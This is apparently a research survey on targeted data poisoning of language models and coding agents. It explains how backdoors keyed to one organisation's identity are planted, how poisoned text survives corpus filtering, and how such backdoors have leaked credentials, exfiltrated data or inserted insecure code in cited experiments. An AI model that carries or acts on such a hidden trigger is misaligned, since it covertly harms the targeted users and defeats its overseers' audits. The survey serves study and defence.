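# Data poisoning that makes a language model act covertly against a chosen user or organisation

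## Training data, backdoors and attacks aimed at one organisation

Data poisoning means placing material in a model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Much of the early research dealt with attacks that made a system worse for everyone. In the narrower attacks described here, the poisoned language model works normally for almost everyone but behaves differently when its input contains signs of one particular person, company or agency. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code for a thousand firms but, at one firm only, copy the source code to an outside server. Security engineers call this exfiltration, which means moving data out of an organisation without its permission.

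### How a language model becomes an agent

Developers build a large language model in stages, and the first and largest is pretraining. In this stage, an algorithm uses a training corpus, a body of text taken mostly from the web, to adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) so that it gradually gets better at predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion weights. Developers scrape this text from a wide range of public sources, and no staff could read it all before a training run.

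A pretrained model only continues the text it receives, so developers post-train it to answer questions as an assistant. They fine-tune it on example conversations, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Post-training datasets are far smaller than the pretraining corpus, and developers choose or commission them more carefully, so an attacker faces different obstacles in reaching them.

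Many assistants now run as agents, meaning that software carries out the model's outputs as actions, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a tool. The result of each action goes back into the model's input, the model produces the next action, and so on until the task is done. This matters for poisoning because a harmful output from an agent can take effect with the user's own permissions, whereas a person may ignore harmful text from a chatbot. It also matters because the agent's input includes file paths, documents and standing instructions from its surroundings, any of which may show whose machine it is running on.

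### What a backdoor is

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of a backdoor. Khilar fine-tunes an open model to name capital cities correctly, even when the user's question suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, however, a short fixed phrase precedes the question and the answer endorses whatever the user suggested. The finished model corrects users' mistakes unless the phrase appears, in which case it repeats them. The phrase is called the trigger, whatever the model does when the trigger is present (here, repeating the mistake) is the payload, and the learned behaviour as a whole is the backdoor. Guessing the phrase is impractical because it is four tokens long and the vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens, which makes about six billion billion candidates.

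Researchers poisoned spam filters and intrusion detectors years before today's language models existed. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, credit a 2013 paper by Geigel with the first Trojan hidden in a neural network. In August 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg set the pattern for later attacks with *BadNets*. They trained a detector for US traffic signs that mistook more than 90% of stop signs for speed-limit signs when the signs bore a sticker the size of a Post-it note. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, depending on the sticker, against 90.0% for a detector trained on clean data. After the team retrained a version of the network to read Swedish signs, the stickers still reduced its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%.

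In Gu and colleagues' attack, the attacker ran the training. Four months later, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) showed that an attack could work without that control. The attacker knew nothing about the model or the rest of the data and could only add images to the training set of a face-recognition system. About 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 were enough to make the system mistake over 90% of people wearing a certain pair of glasses for a person the attacker had chosen.

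*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) covers the move to text in a review of 65 papers. The 2020 attacks on text classifiers used short meaningless strings as triggers, which any reader would notice. Within about a year researchers were using sentence structure instead, and by 2023 the trigger could be a topic or a named person. In 2020, an attack on code-completion models had already singled out particular developers. Researchers have recently extended these attacks to agents. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor planted in a command-line agent through pretraining text alone, with a trigger that arises naturally on the target's own machines.

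### The attacker's aim, stated formally

Write M for the poisoned model and M₀ for the model that the same developer would have obtained from clean data. Following Gu and colleagues, treat the trigger as a yes-or-no property of the input: T(x) = 1 if the input x has it and T(x) = 0 if not. Let B(y) = 1 if the output y contains the payload. The attacker wants both of the following:

- when T(x) = 1, the probability that B(M(x)) = 1 is high;
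- when T(x) = 0, the outputs of M are indistinguishable from those of M₀.

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model produces the payload. The false activation rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it still produces the payload. Chen and colleagues wanted an attack success rate above 90%. They also measured an early form of the false activation rate by testing their system with the wrong pair of glasses, and they wanted that rate to be zero.

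A low false activation rate is not enough to achieve the second aim, because a model can perform worse on ordinary inputs even if it never produces its payload there. Krčo and colleagues backdoored speech-recognition models so that one person's voice triggered the payload. On a standard benchmark of other speakers, their backdoored Whisper model never produced the payload, but its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 13.2%. A customer comparing it with the original would have noticed. Researchers therefore also report performance on clean inputs, or compare the output probabilities of the original and backdoored models. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared these probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and found values below 0.006 on ordinary conversations.

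A false activation rate also depends heavily on which untriggered inputs the researchers test. For one of the audio models that Krčo and colleagues attacked, the rate was 0.3% on one benchmark and 26% on another, and it varied widely between training runs. The hardest inputs are near misses. Lamerton and Roger trained models to encourage extreme acts in favour of one politician when the user held suitable extreme views. The models did so in about 70% of conversations that met the condition and in 1.5% to 2.5% of similar conversations where the user lacked those views. The latter rate rose to 22% when the researchers left such near misses out of the training data. An attacker who wants this selectivity must therefore supply counterexamples as well as examples.

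Even a low false activation rate can expose an attack on a single organisation if most of the model's sessions come from other users. Suppose a model handles ten million sessions a day, a hundred of them from the target. A false activation rate of 0.1% would deliver the payload in about ten thousand sessions a day outside the target, compared with at most a hundred within it, and each unintended delivery would give someone a chance to notice the attack.

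Both aims concern only behaviour. A backdoor that meets the ordinary definition may still leave traces in the weights, which some attackers may want to avoid. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) studies a stricter goal, in which the weights are also computationally indistinguishable from a clean model's, and defines it as a game that no efficient inspector can win.

### User, subject and principal

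An organisation can figure in such an attack in three different ways, and discussions of targeted backdoors often run them together.

The target can be the user, whose presence triggers the behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a test model whose answers take on a political slant only when the user both claims to work for a federal body and asks for a policy position.

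A backdoor's trigger can be the topic under discussion. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies models that give slanted answers whenever a chosen politician or company comes up, whoever is asking. It builds on *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023), in which the poisoned model responds to questions on the chosen topic as though the user had added a hidden instruction.

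The organisation can instead be the principal, the party that benefits, as the politician is in Lamerton and Roger's experiment. They call the model's disposition to serve its principal a secret loyalty, and they distinguish whom it serves from what activates it.

One attack can involve several organisations at once. A backdoor that recognises company A's systems and sends its files to company B has A as its user and B as its principal. The user is the main concern in what follows, and a trigger made of signs of which person or organisation is using the model is an affiliation trigger. (The phrase "identity trigger" is already taken: Fendley and colleagues use it for attacks in which the attacker leaves the input unaltered, after the identity function in mathematics.)

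NIST, writing about classifiers and other predictive models, describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the data the model receives in use. For example, an attacker may have to put a sticker on a stop sign to make a model misread it. When an affiliation trigger is the target's own voice, as in Krčo and colleagues' experiments, or its own file names, the target supplies the trigger by working normally. The attacker then needs no access to the target's systems to set off the behaviour, but cannot choose when it happens and has to predict from outside what the target's inputs will look like.

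### Prompt injection and edited weights

Poisoning differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker gets instructions into a model's input while the model is in use. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in a web page or document that the model reads. NIST attributes the weakness to instructions and data reaching a language model through the same channel. Prompt injection does not change the weights, so the attack ends when the injected text is gone. Poisoning happens before release, perhaps many months before, and affects every copy of the weights. An attacker could combine the two by poisoning a model to react to a rare string and later planting that string on a page that the victim's agent will visit.

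An attacker with access to the weights can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tests both backdoors learned from a mixture of clean and triggered examples and backdoors written directly into the model's parameters. The two methods can produce much the same behaviour, but they require very different access, since an attacker who edits the weights must have the model and then get the victim to run the altered copy.

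The distinction may also matter to anyone searching for a backdoor. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to an inspector who holds the weights, but Khilar points out that these proofs assume the attacker constructs the weights. An attacker limited to poisoning data can only install a trigger that ordinary training can learn. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that a sufficiently equipped inspector could reconstruct any such trigger. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how much work the inspector would need to do.

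### Who could carry out such an attack

Outsiders have the least access. Anyone who can publish on the web can put text where a crawler may collect it, but they can't control whether it passes the developer's filters, what else is in the corpus, or how the model is post-trained. They also can't test the poison on the real training run, so they must rely on smaller models or guesswork.

Developers buy or download collections of example conversations, which gives dataset suppliers a more direct way to influence a model. NIST notes that both instruction tuning and preference training may draw on large numbers of human contributors. A few hundred examples have more effect at these stages than in pretraining. In one study that Fendley and colleagues review, 100 to 500 politically slanted responses were enough to shift a model's answers, including on topics the examples did not cover.

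Attackers who supply whole models have even more freedom. Das and colleagues consider a malicious builder who uploads a model to a public repository for others to use. In published experiments, attackers who must hide their data from the developer usually keep the poison rate, the poisoned share of the training data, at 5% or lower. A malicious builder doesn't have to hide the data, and can poison as much of it as possible while keeping the model useful.

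Chen and colleagues observed in 2017 that one compromised member of a data-collection team could supply enough poisoned data for an attack, since 5 to 50 images sufficed. An employee of an AI company might also be able to add data at a late stage, study the filters and audits in advance, or gain access to the model's weights. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, considers an attacker who replaces a deployed model with a secretly altered one. It does not class this as data poisoning, but says it would probably be easier at companies that do not guard against it.

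A state can combine these positions by publishing text, setting up or buying a supplier, recruiting an employee, and breaking into a developer's systems. Forethought's example of an external attacker is a foreign power with advanced hacking ability. A state may also know more than an outsider about the internal names and habits of the organisation it wants the model to recognise. Forethought also lists a misaligned AI system, acting alone or with people, as a possible attacker. A developer can vet its employees and suppliers, at least in principle, but has no comparable way to vet everyone who writes on the web.

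## How planted text reaches a training corpus

Most text that a stranger posts on the web never reaches a training corpus. Developers discard much of what crawlers collect, usually for reasons unrelated to security. An outsider's chance of poisoning pretraining therefore depends on the share of planted text that survives this filtering.

### From a web page to a corpus

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) follows web comments, such as one posted under a recipe on a cooking blog, through the steps that produced Dolma 3, an open corpus for the Olmo language models. About 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

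A crawler first has to visit the page while the comment is still there. Many sites restrict crawlers through robots.txt, rate limits or terms of use. Common Crawl also saves each page as the server sends it, without running scripts, so its archive lacks anything the scripts would have added.

Extraction software then turns the saved page into plain text. It removes menus, boilerplate and anything else it does not classify as content, sometimes including the comments.

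The remaining text goes through a series of filters:

- Fixed rules remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages of unsuitable length, and pages with strange word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition.
- A language filter removes pages that do not appear to be in English.
- A quality classifier scores each page, and the developer keeps pages that score above a threshold for their topic. Such classifiers usually learn from stand-ins for quality, such as resemblance to Wikipedia or educational value.
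- Deduplication removes documents that repeat others.

These filters judge whole documents, so the comment generally passes or fails along with the recipe above it. They are meant to remove poor text, and a well-written page with one hostile paragraph at the bottom isn't poor by any of these measures.

### Published datasets that changed afterwards

By 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on what an attacker could do after altering a training set, but they had taken for granted that the attacker could get the altered data in. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an attacker could do this. They found two weaknesses, both caused by the delay between someone checking the data and someone else using it.

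The maintainers of many image datasets publish only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images separately, perhaps years later. By then some of the domains have expired, and an attacker can buy them. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets they studied. Some earlier attacks on image models had needed to control only about 0.01% of the training data.

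The other weakness affected periodic snapshots of sites that anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot taken before the revert keeps the vandalism. Because the snapshots followed a predictable schedule, an attacker could sometimes have timed an edit to appear in one.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers, and six of the ten datasets now include cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that no longer match if a file changes. A matching hash shows only that the user has the same file as the maintainer, and the check also rejects files with harmless changes, such as a resized image. For snapshots, the team proposed collecting pages in random order, or waiting long enough for trusted moderators' corrections to take effect. Neither the hashes nor the snapshot measures deal with a page that was already poisoned when the maintainer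 first collected it.

The expired-domain attack matters less for language models trained on Common Crawl, which distributes the pages themselves. Carlini and colleagues also knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes a possible precursor, the Pravda network. This Russian-linked operation has placed manipulated content in open sources, including some language editions of Wikipedia, where developers may later collect it. The content is propaganda with no known hidden trigger, but someone planting a backdoor would also need to get text into sources that developers collect.

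### How often a planted comment survives

Graf and colleagues looked for a route that does not depend on one well-known source, and chose the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the probability that an attempt on a randomly chosen crawled page puts the attacker's text into the finished corpus:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured and injectable)

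A page is injectable if an outsider can add text to it, and the text is captured if it is still there after crawling and extraction. Each factor applies only to the pages that remain after the previous factor.

To estimate the first factor, the team scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. Extraction preserved 71.9% of these. Of the pages that still contained the planted text, 5.5% passed the filters. The fixed rules kept 28.8%, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest. Deduplication made no difference, presumably because pages with the same comment differ in everything else.

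Out of 10,000 crawled pages, about 340 have comments. Planted text would survive extraction on 244 of these, and the three filters would reduce that number to 70, then 28, then 13. The final 13 pages are about 0.13% of those crawled (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055), while the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

In earlier experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to plant text on about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) to get that many into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to one million pages to allow for lower survival rates, and consider this feasible with automated commenting.

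The figure of 190,000 counts attempts on random pages, about 97% of which have no comments. If the attacker went only to pages with comments, the same factors would imply about 6,300 successfully placed comments. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, however, the team found that only 84,429, or 23%, accepted posts without an account. If that share holds generally, an attacker who never registers would succeed on about 0.03% of random pages and need about 820,000 attempts.

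Neither calculation includes moderation, which may be the largest unknown. The simulation put planted text where a real comment already appeared, and that comment had passed any spam filter or moderator on the site. Thousands of similar comments from one source might be blocked. The team posted comments on local copies of common website software with default settings, but didn't test live sites because doing so could have harmed them. They acknowledge that protections not visible in a saved page may make their estimate too high.

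Graf and colleagues compare their figure, 0.13% of crawled pages, with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. Comment sections are therefore potentially a larger target than Wikipedia, the source that earlier work had concentrated on. But one attacker could not easily control twice as much text as Wikipedia contains, since that would require posting on every available page in the crawl. The two percentages also have different bases, and both are shares of pages or documents, not of text. A planted comment may be only a few dozen words at the bottom of a long page.

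Other pipelines might give quite different results. Dolma 3's filters are public, while the large AI companies use their own crawlers and filters, which outsiders can't test. The estimate also covers only English. Graf and colleagues suggest that an attacker could more easily saturate a language with less text on the web, which would put developers of models for such languages at greater risk.

How much planted text survives also depends on its content. The planted text in the main estimate praised one company over a competitor in ordinary prose. Text meant to teach an agent a harmful action under particular conditions could look quite different, and the study did not measure how much of it would survive.

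Pages with planted comments passed the filters slightly less often than pages with their original comments (5.5% against 7.2%), a difference the team does not consider significant. The team also had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the pipeline, but this did not significantly increase survival. Both results fit the earlier point that whether a comment survives depends mainly on the page around it.

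### Advertisements and rewritten text

Anyone can pay an advertising network to put content on thousands of sites without each owner's approval, but Graf and colleagues found that this content does not get into the text of archived pages. Of more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages, 92.9% were empty placeholders for a script to fill, and none contained a text advertisement.

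The team then loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that did run the scripts. Most advertising slots filled, but 75.9% held their content in a separate frame that the surrounding page can't read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but advertisers wrote none of it. Two-thirds of that text was topic suggestions generated by Google, and the rest was stray program code. Browsers isolate advertisements for unrelated security reasons, but this also keeps them out of training data. The team studied only automated advertising networks and left out sponsored articles and other material that a site's owner approves.

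Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects planted text by using GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to paraphrase each paragraph of pages that had passed every filter. Garbled characters survived in 1.2% of documents and passages that repeated an instruction word for word in 1.0%, but claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

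In another group of documents, harmful answers accompanied an arbitrary trigger string. The answers survived rewriting in 70.0% of cases, but the string survived in only 6.7%. Rewriting can therefore remove a trigger while preserving the meaning of its payload. The test did not include affiliation triggers, such as a company's name or the names of its internal systems. Rewriting may protect less well against these, because a paraphrase normally keeps names that matter to the meaning.

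### Fine-tuning datasets and recorded sessions

An attacker who reaches a later stage of training avoids most of these losses. Developers often fine-tune on open datasets assembled by other people. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain* describes how an attacker could contribute poisoned examples to a dataset that developers already trust. The examples then benefit from the dataset's reputation and don't have to pass through a web crawl.

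To train an agent, developers record a capable model as it works through tasks, including its commands and their results, and train another model to imitate the recordings. The supplier of the recordings could alter them. An outsider may also be able to influence them if the recorded model visits live websites, because an attacker can plant instructions on a page. If the model obeys this prompt injection, the recording shows an agent carrying out the attacker's wishes and becomes poisoned training data for the other model.

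Developers commonly keep only the sessions in which the agent completed its task. This removes failed sessions, but a check on the final result would still pass a session in which the agent did something harmful while completing its task.

Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a November 2026 post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, in which an outsider's commands run on the victim's machine. The same month, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the post's authors, measured an attack of this kind in *Kerkoporta*. They fine-tuned two small open models on about 2,400 successful coding sessions recorded from a larger one, along with poisoned versions in which a trigger led to a harmful command. They added a matching clean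 session for each poisoned one, then tested the models on tasks like those in training and on five software projects that the models had not seen.

The attack needed a large share of poisoned data. With ten or fewer poisoned sessions per hundred ordinary ones, it never succeeded on the unfamiliar projects. Average success on those projects ranged from 32.7% to 63.4% with 25 per hundred, depending on the model and payload, and from 84.1% to 94.8% with 50 per hundred. On familiar tasks, the success rate was at least 85.9% at both of these higher levels. The training mixture also included the matching clean sessions, so poisoned sessions made up about 8%, 17% and 25% of it at 10, 25 and 50 per hundred.

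Someone who contributes a few examples to a large shared dataset could not reach such proportions. Syros and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes the finished model. Their three poisoning levels correspond to only about 240, 600 and 1,200 poisoned sessions, and the experiment does not show whether the number or the proportion matters more. The lowest level failed on the unfamiliar projects, although it is close to the 250 documents that sufficed in the earlier pretraining experiments. The two kinds of experiment differ too much for a direct comparison, but they do not support the common assumption that poisoning a later stage of training always takes less poisoned data.

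### Models from suppliers

Many companies start from a model that someone else has trained rather than assembling their own pretraining corpus. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, which is the open model Kimi K2.5 with extensive further training. Such a company inherits its supplier's training data, including anything an attacker put there, and usually can't inspect it.

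Further training offers some protection. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that made models output a command to send out credentials whenever a test input contained the trigger. They then fine-tuned the models on clean coding sessions, and the attack success rate fell from 100% to 20% in a model with seven billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning on clean tasks, the rates were 20% and 8%. A company that adapts a model with such training could greatly weaken a backdoor without knowing it exists, and still release an agent that sometimes leaks credentials.

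Public model repositories scan uploads mainly for malicious code, which some file formats can run as soon as a user opens the file. Security researchers have found malicious files of this kind on public sites. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) explains that safer formats and scanning services address this problem but do not examine what a model does once it is running. The same repositories host adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify an existing model. Users merge and re-upload adapters, so a backdoor can spread well beyond its first download.

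Better records would help a customer trace where a model came from. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, covers dataset descriptions, digital signatures and lineage records, and concludes that they improve transparency but don't establish that a model behaves safely. As with Carlini and colleagues' hashes, a valid signature can only confirm who supplied the file and that nobody has changed it since. Syros and colleagues add that there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded model is free of backdoors.

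### How exposed and how closely watched each route is

The routes differ in how many people can use them and in what the usual checks would notice.

| Entry point | Who can reach it | Usual checks | What the checks can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Anyone who can publish or comment | Site moderation, then language and quality filters | A hostile passage on an otherwise good page |
| Shared fine-tuning datasets | Contributors and maintainers | Maintainers' review, hashes, records of origin | Examples that were poisoned when the maintainer accepted them |
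| Recorded agent sessions | Suppliers, and owners of sites the recording agent visits | Selection of sessions that completed the task | A harmful action in a successful session |
| Third-party models | Model companies, and anyone who can upload to a repository | Scans for code that runs on loading | Learned behaviour |
| The developer's own pipeline | Some employees | Access controls, monitoring of datasets | Changes made directly to the weights |

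Web text is the most exposed, but an attacker who plants text there wastes most of the effort and may never learn whether it worked. Third-party models look like the weaker point for an ordinary company, because an attacker can test the backdoor before release, nothing filters it out afterwards, and the standard scans are designed to detect other things. However, the attacker has to persuade the right company to use the model, which could be difficult when targeting one particular organisation. A contaminated web corpus, by contrast, could affect a model that the organisation already intends to use.

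Fine-tuning data and recorded sessions are easier to monitor than pretraining data because there is much less to read. Automated monitors could examine a few thousand sessions in detail, but doing the same for trillions of tokens would be too expensive. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers routinely run such monitors. Hershkovitz also lists annotation work and insiders as routes for planting text, and judges detection and defence weak relative to the scale of the problem.

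Insiders may be able to bypass these checks, but the evidence on detection is somewhat encouraging. Lamerton and Roger found that the secret loyalties they trained were hard to detect by questioning the model but detectable by monitoring the dataset. Monitoring helps a developer only if it covers the data used in the final run and the person under suspicion can't alter the record.

Monitoring the data would not catch an employee or supplier who changes the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside a network, was enough to turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. Agents built on the most capable current models could identify the anomalous edits, so a company that holds the weights can inspect them for tampering even when there is no poisoned text.

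## How a model can recognise whom it is working for

A language model can infer who is using it only from the tokens in its context and what it learned in training. A backdoor aimed at one organisation therefore has to test the text for signs that the session belongs to that organisation.

As before, T(x) = 1 when the context x contains the trigger. Let G = 1 when the session really belongs to the target and G = 0 otherwise. The attacker wants T(x) to equal G in every session, but G is not part of the input, so a backdoor that responds to its trigger every time can still pick out the wrong people. For example, an employee who asks a general question from a personal account may give no sign of the employer (G = 1, T = 0), while a student who downloads the company's open-source code may show several signs of it (G = 0, T = 1).

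A trained model might produce the payload occasionally after one weak sign and almost always after several, so treating the trigger as yes or no is a simplification. Either way, the attacker has to find signs that distinguish the target from everyone else.

### Where the signs come from

The simplest sign is a direct statement of whom the model is working for. A user may mention an employer. The test model described earlier, for example, showed its political slant to users who claimed to work for a federal body. Often the company itself supplies the statement through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator of an AI product places before every conversation. An internal assistant's system prompt is likely to name the company.

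Agents also collect information that users don't type. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding agent that assembles its system prompt when it starts and adds a block of information about its surroundings. If such a block includes the name of a directory or repository (a software project's collection of files), the name may identify the owner.

Account details can enter the context too, and a work email address usually contains the employer's name. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested whether models could name the writer of a text. In an early run, the coding tool Claude Code quoted the account holder's email address while identifying a text the account holder had written. The team then ran nearly all its tests through a plain programming interface to keep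 such details out.

An organisation's files also contain identifying details, such as copyright notices, authors' names and the names of internal modules. Even without names, code may be recognisable by its layout, choice of libraries or comments. Prose may be recognisable by its style, and its subject matter can be just as revealing.

Some of these signs are explicit, such as a company's name in a copyright notice. A model can learn to react to the name much as it would to any other word. Other signs are only evidence of who the user is. An unusual library, a regional spelling and a specialist topic might together suggest one research group, but the model must already associate that combination with the group or learn to do so from the poisoned data. Inferring identity this way could still work after an organisation has removed its name from everything, but the model would make more mistakes.

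Both kinds are harder to screen for than the rare strings that many earlier attacks used. A meaningless string stands out because it occurs almost nowhere else, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting usually destroys it. A company's name occurs in news reports, manuals and job advertisements, and if a developer deleted all of these, the model would know nothing about the company. When the model is in use, a company that discovered a meaningless trigger string could strip it from its inputs, but a coding agent needs the real names of files and modules to do its work. With inferred signs, there may be no particular word to search for.

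### A code completer that singled out one project

In *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), Schuster, Song and colleagues presented what they believed was a new type of attack, one that affects only certain users of a model. They attacked code completers, which suggest what comes next as a programmer types. They trained two completers on 2,800 popular repositories from the code-hosting site GitHub. One used the language model GPT-2, which reads code as text. The other followed Pythia, a design in Microsoft's Visual Studio editor that reads a parsed version of the code and ignores comments.

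The payload was an insecure suggestion where the programmer had to make a security decision. It could be a weak encryption mode, an obsolete version of the SSL protocol for secure connections, or too few rounds of computation when turning a password into an encryption key. Programmers already make these mistakes, so the suggestions would not look strange.

To find features that would identify a target, the team looked for names and short passages that appeared near the top of many of the target's files and were rare elsewhere. These could identify a company, a repository or a single developer. In 60% of the more than 200 repositories studied, three such features were enough to cover over half of the files. This fell to 50% of repositories when the features could not include comments. The features almost always matched fewer than 1% of files from other projects.

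The poisoned files paired the target's features with the insecure choice. Similar files without those features contained a secure choice, as counterexamples. In one case study, the only feature that identified the target project was an unusual layout of blank and comment lines at the top of each file. After the attack, GPT-2's confidence in a weak encryption mode rose from 2.4% to 100% in that project and fell from 5.2% to 0.7% in four files from other projects.

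The larger experiments used ten repositories to test direct fine-tuning of the finished model and nine to test the weaker attack, in which the attacker could only add files to the training corpus. The table shows the share of tests in which the model's first suggestion was the insecure choice. Before the attacks, this share never exceeded 3.7%.

| Model and insecure choice | Fine-tuned: target's files | Fine-tuned: other files | Files added to corpus: target's files | Files added to corpus: other files |
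|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encryption mode | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSL version | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, password encryption | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, encryption mode | 27.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSL version | 58.2% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

An attacker who could fine-tune GPT-2 got a selective backdoor, while one who could only add files got a much less selective one, which gave the insecure suggestion to outsiders about half as often as to the target. One of the Pythia attacks failed completely and the other did better than fine-tuning, so the result depended heavily on the model and the payload.

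The attacks were hard to detect from the model's ordinary performance. Clean GPT-2 included the correct completion in its top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, compared with 91.1% to 92.0% after targeted fine-tuning and 92.6% to 92.9% after corpus poisoning.

The tests were somewhat favourable to the attacker. Schuster and colleagues took the identifying features from the same files on which they tested the attack, whereas a real attacker would have to hope that a project's future files resembled its old ones. They also inserted the security decisions into the test files. Separately, a code completer only makes suggestions, which a programmer can reject.

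The defences did poorly. Two of them look for training examples that produce unusual activity inside the model, and the team gave both an advantage by supplying the attacker's own poisoned files as examples. Against the targeted attacks, activation clustering caught 73% to 100% of the poisoned files but also flagged 41% to 55% of the clean ones. Spectral signatures, a related statistical method, caught 42% to 100% and wrongly flagged 18% to 90%. A developer who used either method to filter the training data would have discarded a large part of it.

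Fine-pruning, which removes the least active units in the network and then retrains it on clean data, worked better. For GPT-2, it reduced the share of insecure first suggestions in the target's files to between 0% and 3.3%, but Pythia still suggested the obsolete SSL version first in about a third of the target's files. Fine-pruning also lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia, a larger drop than the attacks themselves had typically caused.

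The team also checked whether poisoned files resembled the target's code closely enough to be detected. A standard tool for detecting copied software matched an average of 42 lines between the target's files and the attacker's, and 46 between the target's files and a random selection from the corpus. Schuster and colleagues expected a search for the target's distinctive features to be more effective, but someone would have to run it separately for every possible target, including those whose code is private. A company knows its own features best, but it could run this search only if the developer gave it access to the corpus.

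### A whole codebase as the trigger

Mada tried a similar attack on recent models in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a study for the security company AISLE. He fine-tuned five open models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion weights, to repair security flaws correctly. When the code belonged to the kernel of the Linux operating system, the models also inserted a harmless marker line. The training data included clean repairs to other programs in the same programming language, including other operating-system kernels, to stop the models from reacting to code that merely resembled Linux.

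All five models inserted the marker in all 613 kernel tests, most of them on files held out of training, and in none of the 328 other tests. They also repaired the flaw correctly each time. They distinguished the two kinds of test much more cleanly than GPT-2 did in 2020, although the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on one graphics processor and cost about $30.

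AISLE has a commercial interest in the threat because it sells security systems that run on a customer's own machines, but the experiment's design limits the result more. Mada had full control of the fine-tuning, so the result applies to a malicious supplier and is weak evidence about an outsider who plants text on the web. The models also received both a file path and code in the kernel's style, and the experiment did not test the two cues separately. The models may have relied almost entirely on the path, which is an explicit sign.

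Recognising the Linux kernel is different from recognising an organisation, because programmers at many companies and universities work on it. A private codebase would identify its owner much better, but an attacker would first need to know what it looked like, perhaps from a former employee, stolen files or fragments the company had published.

### Signs that never appeared in training

The model may also react to signs that the attacker never included. If the poisoned examples mention several of a company's products, and the model has already learned who makes them, it might come to respond to the company in general. It could then react to another product or an office address that appeared in none of the examples, which a defender could not find by searching the poisoned data. Researchers call a backdoor inductive when its trigger comes from this kind of generalisation.

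Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors*, measured this kind of generalisation with a trigger unrelated to affiliation. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code when its prompt suggested that it was one of several AI agents working together, and secure code when it appeared to be working alone. On programming tasks held out of training, it produced the vulnerability in nearly every multi-agent test and in none of the 108 tests in each single-agent condition. One single-agent condition filled the prompt with multi-agent vocabulary while making clear that the model was working alone, so the vocabulary alone did not trigger the vulnerable code.

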